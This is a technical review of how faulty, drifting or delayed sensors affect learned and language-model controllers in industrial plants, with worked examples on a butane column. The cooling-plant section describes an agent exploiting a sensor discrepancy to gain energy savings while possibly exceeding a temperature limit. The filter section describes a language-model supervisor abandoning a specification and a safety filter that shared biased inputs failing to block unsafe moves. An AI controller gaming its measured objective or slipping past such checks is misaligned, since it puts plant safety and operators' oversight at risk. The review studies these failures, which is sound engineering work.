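In Saad Saoud's *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing*, sensor errors did little harm to a controller that boosts ventilation in a simulated building zone when the carbon dioxide reading reaches 1,000 ppm. The study compared it with an otherwise identical controller that received the true concentration. With normal sensor errors, the two made different decisions in 2.59% of the 15-minute steps. Multiplying the sensor drift by eight raised this to 7.00%, but energy use, comfort and the share of time above 1,000 ppm barely changed.

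There are several reasons not to expect the same result on the butane column. The simulated drift was a random walk, equally likely to go up or down, so unnecessary and missed boosts were almost equally common and their effects could cancel in the averages. Control also had little influence on the result, since carbon dioxide exceeded 1,000 ppm 48.2% of the time with no control and 41.3% with accurate readings. The study counted a change as material only if it reached 2 percentage points, more than a quarter of that 6.9-point benefit.

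The more important difference is that the building controller makes an on-or-off decision every 15 minutes, so it can undo a wrong one at the next step. The butane optimizer lowers a setpoint from its previous value, so its errors add up.

The building study also tested a common precaution, taking the median of the last three readings. This raised the disagreement from 2.59% to 6.31% with normal sensor errors, and brought no meaningful benefit. A median removes isolated spikes, but it also delays the response to real changes.

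### The self-correcting irrigation agent

A study of irrigation reports the largest gain from a learned remedy for a faulty sensor. Monroy, Paco and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Long-Term Autonomy*, trained two agents to keep soil moisture at 0.6 by giving a short pulse of water, a long pulse or none. One agent received only the reading from a drifting sensor. The other also received a prediction from a digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the real system. In a nine-year simulation with weather data from Arequipa, Peru, the second agent earned what the paper calls a 722% higher reward than the first.

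The rewards were 415,662 and 57,556, the first 7.2 times the second. The typical deviation from the target moisture fell by 53%, from 0.48 to 0.22, but 0.22 is still more than a third of the target.

The twin is independent of the sensor fault only because its output is the simulator's true moisture. The second agent therefore had a perfect sensor and could ignore the drifting one instead of correcting for it. The first agent had only the drifting sensor. Monroy and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed a perfect twin, and leave imperfect ones to future work.

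The baseline was also very weak. The sensor drifted upward by 0.001 a day for nine years without recalibration, and by the end it read about 3.3 too high, against a target of 0.6. The soil seemed wet, so the first agent stopped watering. The paper describes the drift during training as near zero but gives the same daily rate as in the test, so the training conditions are unclear. Either way, 3.3 is far more than the sensor could drift at that rate over one year of weather data.

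If moisture is measured from 0 to 1, a range check would have caught the fault. With the soil at its target, the reading would pass 1 after 400 days, before the collapse the paper places between days 500 and 1,000. A fairer test would compare the second agent with one whose sensor has a range check and a yearly calibration, and with a simple rule that waters the soil whenever the twin's value is too low.

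A real twin would be less useful. A model driven by weather data would not share the sensor's drift, but it would build up its own errors, for example if a sprinkler blocked. Engineers would probably correct these errors with readings from the soil sensor, which would bring the drift into the twin.

### Training with faults and estimating the bias

A developer can add random faults to the simulated readings during training. For the butane column, each training run might start with a thermocouple bias between −2 and +2°C, while the reward depends on the true vapour pressure. If the thermocouple is the policy's only source of information about the tray, the policy cannot infer the bias. With a large enough penalty for violations, it would learn a back-off for the worst case, stopping at an estimate of 57 kPa because the true value might be 60. With more inputs, such as the steam flow, it might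 also learn to infer the bias.

The reward must not be calculated from the faulty reading, because the policy would then earn the full reward for holding the wrong value. A simulator can supply the true state instead, but a running plant cannot, so the policy has to learn about faults before deployment.

Amna, Zeeshan and Raheel (2026), in *Fault-Aware Hybrid MPC–Reinforcement Learning Framework for Adaptive Sensor Bias Handling*, trained a supervisor on a simulated industrial furnace with biased sensors. The supervisor chooses among several tunings of a model predictive controller, based on tracking errors and differences between predicted and measured temperatures. Training converged in 57 episodes with a constant temperature target and a negative bias, but had not converged after 120 episodes with changing targets. The method is also limited because a new tuning changes how the furnace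 responds but does not by itself remove a constant offset in the reading.

A more direct remedy is to estimate the bias along with the state of the plant. A reading of 94°C could mean a tray at 94°C with an accurate thermocouple or a tray at 92°C with a bias of 2°C. To tell which, the software needs another measurement that depends on the true temperature but not on the thermocouple. Control engineers call this condition observability. *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists observability among the outstanding challenges for learned control.

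On the butane column, the laboratory result can serve as the other measurement. Suppose engineers expect thermocouple biases to have a standard deviation of 1°C. This shifts the estimated vapour pressure by 1.5 kPa, which is a variance of 2.25 kPa². If random differences between the laboratory and the soft sensor have a variance of 1.25 kPa², a Kalman filter attributes this share of any difference to the bias:

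2.25 / (2.25 + 1.25) = 0.64.

If the laboratory result is 3 kPa above the estimate, the filter raises the estimate by 1.9 kPa and puts the thermocouple's bias at 1.3°C. If a second result is also 3 kPa above the original estimate, the total correction reaches 78% of the error. The method resembles the bias update, except that its gain is calculated from stated uncertainties and falls as evidence accumulates. For a thermocouple that drifts, engineers must also configure the filter to let the bias change, or its gain will eventually fall close to zero. *Adaptive Sensor Fault-Tolerant Control for Distributed Parameter Systems*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, uses a related technique, an adaptive observer, to handle sensor drift.

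The bias estimate is only as accurate as the model it is based on. If a new feed causes the 3 kPa difference, this filter will attribute the difference to thermocouple bias and apply the wrong correction when the tray temperature changes.

Other methods replace the reading before the controller uses it. *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* (2021) generates several candidate temperatures, selects one based on its assessed accuracy and passes it to a learned controller. *Dual stage soft sensor based fault reconstruction* uses a neural network to reconstruct the signal of a faulty oxygen sensor in a wastewater plant and reports an 18.4% improvement in aeration energy savings.

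### Histories and the age of each value

Late measurements call for a different remedy. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) defines an observation delay of *τ* by

*oₜ* = *sₜ₋τ*,

where *s* is the true state and *o* is what the controller receives. If the policy also has a record of its own moves since the measurement, it can work out roughly what has happened in the meantime.

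Suppose a laboratory result for the butane column is 57 kPa, and the optimizer has lowered the reboiler setpoint by 1.2°C since an operator took the sample. At 1.5 kPa per degree, the vapour pressure should now be about 58.8 kPa. A policy that receives only the laboratory result would act as if it had 3 kPa of room below the limit, when it has about 1.2 kPa. The calculation assumes that the feed has not changed, which becomes less likely as the result gets older.

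A history also helps with detecting a frozen reading. If the optimizer has lowered the setpoint six times and the tray temperature reading has not changed, a policy that receives both records can learn that something is wrong. A constant bias can't be detected this way, because the reading still falls by the expected amount after every move.

The source of the delay does not matter for the decision. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) adds the time to receive a measurement, the time to choose an action and the time before the action takes effect. It also assumes that the agent uses observations strictly in the order they were generated. In a plant, one lost laboratory sample would then hold up every later result, so the software needs a rule for when to skip a missing sample.

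*Sampling to Achieve the Goal* (2024) includes the age of the latest observation in the decision problem and models how the choice of when to sample changes that age. An optimizer built this way could request an extra naphtha sample before a large move. It would also need training on realistic ages, including the 28 hours reached at the butane column when one laboratory result goes missing. Without that training, its behaviour at that age would be unpredictable.

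### Filters that check each move

Another safeguard is a filter between the policy and the plant that blocks or corrects unsafe moves. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, tested one on a simulated distillation column where a language model writes composition setpoints every five minutes. The filter works in four steps:

1. It copies the current state of the column.
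2. It simulates the next 30 minutes with the proposed setpoints.
3. It checks the result against nine limits on purity, liquid levels, flows and valve positions.
4. If the simulation breaks a limit, it blocks the proposal and keeps the last setpoints it accepted.

At one operating point, the language model sometimes abandoned the product specification. The filter reduced the worst accumulated error there from 11.5 to 0.77. In a larger test the filter intervened 590 times, 534 of them because the specification lay exactly on a safety limit. An economic optimizer also runs at limits much of the time, so engineers would need to leave a margin between its targets and the filter's limits. Compared with a linear model predictive controller, the unfiltered language model reached new targets better when the column was away from its normal operating point, but its error was about ten times as large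 when it had to reject disturbances.

Rosenthal's filter starts from the exact values of all 82 variables in the simulated column. Those exact values aren't available in a real plant, so the filter would have to start from instrument readings and estimates, probably the same ones the policy uses.

On the butane column, this would defeat the filter. Suppose the thermocouple reads 2°C high, so the estimated vapour pressure is 57 kPa when the true value is 60. The optimizer proposes to lower the reboiler setpoint by 0.5°C, and the filter correctly predicts a rise of 0.75 kPa. Starting from 57, it predicts 57.75 and accepts the move. It accepts three more moves, which bring the estimate to 60 and the true value to 63, before blocking the fifth. A perfect model of the column would give the same result, because the error is in the starting estimate. A filter that started from an independent vapour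 pressure analyser would block the first move.

A learned filter can share even more with the policy. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (Durkin, Stolte and colleagues, 2025) adds one to policies for a simulated polymer reactor. A neural network estimates a penalty for each possible action in the current state, and the software adjusts the policy's action in the direction that lowers the penalty. This correction made the policies more stable. But the policy and the network receive the same state, so a biased temperature reading would cause errors in both. Both also learn from past operating data and may be wrong in the same way where those data are sparse.

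Filters are still useful against bad decisions based on good readings. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that correcting the actions of a learned controller first trained to imitate existing control reduced temperature violations far more than adding penalties to the reward. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a simulation-based check for a reactor with a worn pump or a restricted cooling valve. If the readings are accurate, such a check can reject a reasonable-looking setpoint that the damaged equipment could never reach. In STPA's terms, these filters address class 1 scenarios, but they address class 2 scenarios only if at least one of their inputs is independent of the faulty signal.

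### What the simulations leave out

Researchers often have little data to guide their choice of which faults to simulate. Samuelsson and colleagues knew of no earlier estimate of how large ammonium sensor biases are in practice. They limited the bias to 1 mg/L because a sensor reading more than 1 mg/L too low would show a negative concentration at the controller's target. The 25% loss is therefore an estimate of the effect of such a bias, not of how often plants have one.

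The study also covered combinations of faults better than most. Testing seven factors at three levels each would take 2,187 simulations, so it used a standard design that needs only 57. It found just one large interaction between two biased sensors, which suggests that the effects of several faults mostly add up. But the design is meant to leave out cases where every factor is at an extreme, and the study excludes storms, which can foul several sensors on the same day that they overload the plant.

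The simulations also leave out operators and maintenance staff, which can bias the results in either direction. A farmer would have noticed the dry soil in the simulated field in Peru, but the simulation ran for nine years without one. People can also cause problems that the simulations omit, such as returning a thermocouple from calibration with the wrong setting or widening an optimizer's limits because it has been saving steam. The simulated faults, too, mostly just add a number to a reading. In a plant, a broken thermocouple can also change a status, make the DCS hold the last value and switch a loop to manual control, and each of these steps can go wrong.

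Simplified assumptions about building occupancy or computing load inflate simulated performance, according to the data-centre review, and researchers have seen learned controllers get worse in the field as conditions changed. The building-control review describes one learned agent that was tested both in simulation and in a real building. In simulation, it controlled temperature as well as an ideal model predictive controller but used 29% more energy. In the real building, over a two-month cooling season, it controlled temperature 68% better than the best rule-based controller and used no more energy. Because the agent was compared with a much weaker controller in the building than in simulation, the two results do not show how much of its simulated performance it kept in the building.

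## What records from operating plants show

Records from an operating plant contain only the errors that somebody noticed, because the plant's state is known only through its instruments and laboratory. A simulator stores the true state, which lets researchers count every violation. Most published accounts of operating plants also come from people who supplied, built or bought the system.

### The ENEOS butadiene column

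ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, uses a controller trained by reinforcement learning on a distillation column that purifies butadiene at its Yokkaichi plant. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026) reports a talk about the controller by company manager Yoshiro Sakura. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the column's level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. ENEOS chose the column because conventional control had not fully solved this problem, and did not change the loops that already worked well.

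ENEOS and its supplier Yokogawa built a dynamic simulator from plant data and trained the controller in it. They trained it further if engineers could not easily explain its behaviour or if its energy benefit was unclear. For the next six months the controller only made recommendations, which operators reviewed and typed into the DCS if they agreed. It then took direct control within rule-based limits. The existing alarms and interlocks (logic that blocks or stops equipment in dangerous conditions) stayed active, and operators could switch the controller off.

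From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the controller ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. Over the next year, it handled a seasonal temperature swing of about 40°C and day-to day changes in the feed, and used about 40% less steam than manual control. According to Sakura, the controller has been in routine use for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, without model-related problems.

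This is good evidence that a learned controller can run a real column for years, but it is little evidence of how one handles bad measurements. Yokogawa sponsored the article, and Sakura was speaking at Yokogawa's user conference. The article does not mention sensor faults, and "model-related problems" may exclude them, since a plugged transmitter is an instrument problem even when the controller acts on its reading. The task may also be easier than the butane column's, because an instrument can measure a liquid level directly.

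One column is also a small sample. If bad readings misled such a controller once every 16 months on average, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no such event in four years.

### Imubit's refinery optimizers

Imubit's optimizer at the Big West refinery is closer to the butane example because it depends on soft sensors, which the developers build first. According to the supplier's account in PTQ, refineries also use these soft sensors during start-ups to decide when a product is good enough for the on-specification tank, which avoids hours of sending valuable product to be reprocessed.

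Start-up is a demanding use for a soft sensor. Engineers often remove start-up data before fitting one, as Weaver does, and it is unclear from the account whether Imubit keeps it. The same estimate can determine both how the unit runs and which tank receives the product, in which case the choice of tank gives no independent protection against errors in the estimate.

Hydrocarbon Processing's *Imubit launches closed-loop AI optimization solution powered by reinforcement learning* reports more than 90 closed-loop applications, refinery margin increases of $0.30 to $0.50 a barrel, and up to 30% lower natural gas use in rotary kilns. PTQ also reports more than 90 applications, but in refining alone. Neither article reports how many applications customers later switched off, how often operators intervened, or what happened when a soft sensor was wrong. The figures suggest wide use but don't show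 how reliable the applications are.

### Sensor faults in two cooling plants

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives a more detailed account of sensor problems. The researchers, from DeepMind, Google and the building-controls supplier Trane, tested a learned agent on two plants that chill water for air conditioning. One served a university campus and the other a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes the agent chose settings such as the chillers' temperature setpoints and the number of pumps. The agent and Trane's rule-based controller ran on alternate days for three months at each site. The agent used 9% less energy than Trane's controller on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use building.

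The plants' data contained most of the faults that researchers inject in simulations, including gaps, physically implausible values, sudden jumps and stuck readings. Some sensors also used different units from the limits the agent had to respect. The team recalculated some values, inferred others from related measurements and dropped the rest from the training data. They made a checklist from what they had learned at the first site, which made the work at the second much quicker.

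Similar faults appeared during live control. Automatic checks caught many of them, and the software filled short gaps with earlier readings. The team found others only by watching the agent closely or noticing that the plant had switched it off. The plant did this automatically if the agent violated a limit by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce an action, and Trane then had to switch the agent back on by hand. Luo and colleagues do not count the faults, so the share that the automatic checks missed is unknown.

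Switch-offs probably reveal sensor faults in one direction more often than in the other. If a temperature has an upper limit, a sensor that reads too high can cause a switch-off, which staff will investigate, while one that reads too low can let the agent push the true temperature past the limit without triggering anything.

Luo and colleagues also found sensor drift by comparing two readings of nearly the same water. Each chiller has a sensor at its outlet, and another sits on the pipe that all the chillers feed. When only one chiller runs, the two sensors should read about the same, but they often differed. In one plot, the difference changed abruptly after someone recalibrated the chillers' sensors.

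The agent learned to exploit one such difference. It was trying to keep the water in the common pipe as warm as possible, up to a limit of 45°F. One chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the common sensor, so when the chiller's setpoint was 45°F, the common sensor showed only 43°F. The agent raised the setpoint to 47°F, which brought the common sensor's reading to 45°F.

Luo and colleagues list this among the agent's improvements, and it was an improvement if the common sensor was accurate. But if the chiller's sensor was accurate and the common sensor read 2°F low, the water was actually at 47°F, 2°F over its limit. The two readings and the agent's move would be the same in both cases, so only a third measurement could show which sensor was accurate.

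A learned correction of this kind can also become wrong when a technician repairs the sensor. If recalibration removed the 2°F difference, a setpoint of 47°F would produce water at 47°F until the agent adapted. The agent retrained every day on all the data collected so far. A month of data contains around 10,000 samples and each day adds about 300, so the old relation could outweigh the new one for some time.

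The trials also confirmed that it is hard to learn a setpoint's effect from data recorded under tight control. The rule-based controller had repeated many of the same choices, so early versions of the model often predicted well without using the agent's actions. The team found this by changing one action at a time and checking whether the prediction moved as engineers expected. They eventually trained only on data from the agent's own operation, although they had about ten times as much from the rule-based controller.

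*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes this work as two live field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout. It does not count Google's earlier data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the controller may have been predictive. Among later deployments, *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites energy savings of 14% to 21% from a learned controller in a production data centre. A faulty sensor can increase such savings. In the chiller example, warmer water saves energy whether or not it breaks the limit.

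### Why soft sensors become inaccurate

Engineers have used soft sensors in plants for decades, and some published examples did not work well. One comes from Syncrude, a Canadian oil-sands company that pipes a froth of bitumen and water from one site to another. If the froth contains too much water, the company has to reprocess it and may lose bitumen, but too little water can plug the pipeline.

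In *Froth Pipeline Water Content Estimation and Control*, Miao, Xu and colleagues describe how Syncrude tried to measure the water content of froth in a pipeline. Two online analysers, one for each of the pipeline's two pumping trains, were so unreliable that their readings sometimes fell below zero. A soft sensor fitted to plant data needed a lot of maintenance and could not cover every way of running the pipeline, especially when froth passed through the pipe that connects the two trains. The researchers replaced it with a soft sensor based on mass balances.

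On Train 1, the new soft sensor's readings still differed from the laboratory results, and Miao and colleagues suspect errors in the field instruments. Their published figures imply a constant error of about 1.6 percentage points of water. The column labelled root-mean-square error appears to contain mean squared errors, because three of its four values are almost exactly the squares of the standard deviations. A bias update removed the constant error but barely changed the scatter, which had a standard deviation of 1.17 points before the update and 1.19 after. The update made little difference on Train 2, which had no large constant error.

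The theory of bias updates predicts this, and it also shows how an update can leave the cause of the error in place. The paper does not identify a faulty instrument or report a repair. Syncrude then used the corrected estimates for automatic control. Compared with 2012, the standard deviation of the water content fell from 2.3 to 1.2 points on Train 1 and from 2.5 to 1.6 on Train 2. It is unclear whether these figures come from laboratory results or from the soft sensor. If they come from the soft sensor, part of the improvement could be in the estimate and not in the actual water content, because the controller acts on the estimate.

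An optimizer at Showa Denko's ethylene plant in Oita, Japan, uses a soft sensor to estimate the aromatics in cracked gasoline, which the laboratory measures only about once a day. Kano and Ogawa, in *The State of the Art in Advanced Chemical Process Control in Japan*, report a study by Fujiwara and colleagues, who tested a regression model on 300 days of the plant's data from 2007 and refitted it after each daily result. The model developed a bias after day 100 because the plant changed the pressure of a compressor, and the daily refits did not remove it.

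Fujiwara and colleagues proposed building a small new model for every estimate, using the past samples that most resembled current conditions. The method cut the typical error from 1.33 to 0.90 percentage points. When a plant returns to an earlier way of operating, the method can use the old samples at once, while a model that gives priority to recent data has to relearn those conditions.

The plant later adopted a related method for live control. The aromatics had to stay above a lower limit, and a hotter cracking furnace produces more of them. According to Kim (2014), in *Statistical Modeling Method for Efficiency Improvement of Industrial Processes*, the plant had kept the furnace hotter than necessary because the earlier soft sensor's estimates were poor. With the new soft sensor, the error fell by 30% and operating costs fell by about 0.6%. Some laboratory results were below the limit,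 which Kim considers acceptable because the violations were short.

This plant responded to inaccurate estimates with a larger margin, so it used more energy but did not become less safe. It could respond this way because daily laboratory results showed the errors. Kim's figures compare May and June 2011 with October and November 2011, so a difference in season or feed may explain part of the gain. However, the system had run stably for more than two years when Kim wrote.

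Installing an optimizer can make a soft sensor inaccurate. Zong and colleagues list a change of control policy as a cause of drift in validated soft sensors, along with sensor drift, new feedstock and equipment maintenance. In *Consider Robust Inferential Sensors* (Chemical Processing, 2014), three employees and one former employee of the chemical company Dow warn that a soft sensor will not perform adequately after a plant introduces a new control system, and they recommend developing a new model. A soft sensor that worked well under manual operation therefore needs retesting after the optimizer starts.

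The Dow article also estimates that at least 30% of soft sensors are used in conditions 20% outside the range of the data used to build them. It gives no count or list of plants, and it promotes a type of soft sensor that it claims can stay reliable that far outside the range. Still, the estimate suggests that using soft sensors outside their training range is a common problem.

### How plants notice errors and rebuild models

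The simplest check is to compare each laboratory or analyser result with the soft sensor's estimate. When they disagree, the measurement can be at fault, although Kano and Ogawa report that engineers in industry usually blame the soft sensor. For example, if the line that feeds an analyser becomes blocked, the analyser can no longer measure the current product, and a bias update would spoil a correct estimate. Researchers at the Oita plant therefore combined the soft sensor with statistical monitoring of its inputs, so that simple rules could help detect a faulty analyser.

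*Semi-supervised online soft sensor maintenance experiences in the chemical industry* (Lu and Chiang, 2018) describes two indicators. The first warns when the inputs move away from the data used to build the model, before any laboratory result is available. The second tracks the smoothed difference between laboratory results and the model's estimates, which reveals slow deterioration. On the butane column, only the second indicator would reliably detect a drifting thermocouple, and it would need laboratory results to do so.

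There is no standard interval for rebuilding a model. The Dow article recommends refitting a model's parameters every quarter, or whenever its predictions start to deteriorate. The Oita system builds a local model for each estimate, but its database still needs maintenance. For aromatics, it keeps 395 samples from one year permanently and adds the 30 newest. At one result a day, replacing all 30 after a lasting change takes about a month.

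Lu and Chiang report that industry usually rebuilds models on recent data, which they consider unreliable when those data contain outliers, shutdowns or other upsets. Their method updates only the averages and spreads of the variables and leaves the fitted relation between them unchanged. In tests that replayed industrial data, the method improved predictions and alerted engineers when the original model was poor enough to need rebuilding.

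Fully rebuilding a soft sensor can take weeks because the plant first has to collect new data. Kano (2023), in *Evolution and Challenges of Virtual Sensing Technology*, describes a soft sensor for printer toner quality that took 40 days to rebuild after equipment changes. Reusing knowledge from the old equipment cut this to 10 days. An optimizer that depends on such a soft sensor must either have a safe way to operate or stay off until the rebuild is finished.

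Dow's soft sensors for nitrogen oxide emissions from two gas turbines had an unusually good check, a relative accuracy audit that regulations require at least once a year. Dow installed the soft sensors in 2004, and over ten years they met the 7.5% accuracy needed for a yearly schedule in every audit but one, after which the next audit was due in six months. Dow did not need a new form of model after it mechanically rebuilt the turbines in 2008. These are selected success stories, but the outside audits make them stronger evidence than a supplier's claim that its soft sensor works well.

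### Surveys of engineers

In 2009 a committee of the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science asked its member companies about process control. Kano and Ogawa report that the answers covered 439 soft sensors, 331 of them on distillation columns. The engineers named these problems:

| Problem | Share of answers |
|---|---:|
| Accuracy loss as the process changes | 29% |
| Time and cost of collecting data | 22% |
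| Work of building the model | 14% |
| Work of preparing the data | 7% |
| Poor accuracy from the start | 7% |
| Accuracy loss in new operating conditions | 7% |
| Difficulty of judging reliability | 7% |
| Cost not justified by the benefit | 7% |

Loss of accuracy after installation therefore accounts for 36% of the answers. However, only 15 companies answered, according to Kim. Kano and Ogawa do not give the number of answers behind the percentages, but 14 answers would produce almost exactly these shares, so the 29% may represent only four answers. The shares also measure what engineers considered a problem, not how many soft sensors had each problem.

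The same survey covered 305 applications of model predictive control. Of the answers about maintenance, 44% cited the transfer of engineering knowledge to other staff and 33% cited the response to deteriorating performance. Kano and Ogawa add that a shortage of process control engineers makes these problems worse. A learned optimizer may need even more specialised maintenance, and its soft sensors add to the work.

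Companies reported similar problems with hardware sensors in an earlier questionnaire by the same committee. Slides by CPSE Lab (2013) give the results from 26 companies in 2003. Time-consuming maintenance made up 27% of the problems, the need for calibration 21%, deterioration with age 15%, insufficient accuracy 13% and slow response 10%.

Both surveys predate the current learned optimizers, but later reviews still rely on the 2009 results. *Virtual Sensing Technology in Process Industries* (Kano and Fujiwara, 2013) uses recent survey results to identify changes in the process, differences between individual units of equipment, and the reliability of soft sensors as three practical issues. Kano's 2023 review adds that many sites build a soft sensor but never use it for automatic control because they doubt its reliability. Published closed-loop results therefore come from sites where engineers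 trusted the estimates enough to use them for control.

### Faults that nobody reports

Published successes can be misleading, as the history of neural networks in soft sensors shows. According to the Dow article, suppliers and journals reported a "spectacular record of successful applications" of soft sensors from the early 1990s, many of them based on neural networks. Kano writes that many Japanese companies adopted such models at the time. By the 2009 survey most had disappeared, and only 3 of the 439 soft sensors used a neural network. Linear models were accurate enough within the narrow range of normal operation, and engineers found the neural networks troublesome to rebuild.

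Published success stories give little indication of how often plants remove soft sensors. A plant that removes one after two years has little reason to write an article about it, and a supplier has even less. Plants may remove today's learned optimizers as often as soft sensors or less often, but the number of installations does not show which. A more useful figure would be the share still in automatic control after several years, with the reasons for each removal.

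Near misses are even harder to find, because a plant may not want to reveal that it nearly exceeded a legal limit, and an event that damaged nothing can look too minor to report. Luo and colleagues are an exception, because they set out to describe the difficulties of their trials. *GVFs in the Real World* (2023), which tested learned predictions at a drinking-water plant, also describes its data as noisy and often incomplete. These accounts show that the faults occur, but not how often.

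Calculating how often sensors drift unnoticed requires the number of sensors in a plant, their time in service, and the number of errors a later independent check found. The questionnaires give only counts of complaints, and the cooling trials list types of fault without numbers. The records from Dow's turbines come closest, with about 20 yearly audits of two soft sensors and one result that missed the 7.5% mark. That result cannot be applied to thermocouples, pressure transmitters or wastewater probes, which fail in other ways and may have no comparable audit.

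Faults that the control system masks are especially likely to be missing from the records. Suppose the butane column's thermocouple reads 2°C high for several months. No alarm sounds, and the DCS logs normal operation. A laboratory result of 63 kPa then leads to a bias update, which the historian stores as a routine correction to the soft sensor. At the next calibration, a technician notes the 2°C error in a maintenance file and adjusts the transmitter.

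The laboratory database, the historian and the maintenance file together hold all the evidence of the violation, in the form of one high sample, one model correction and one routine calibration. Unless somebody compares the dates, staff will treat these as separate events and report no incident.
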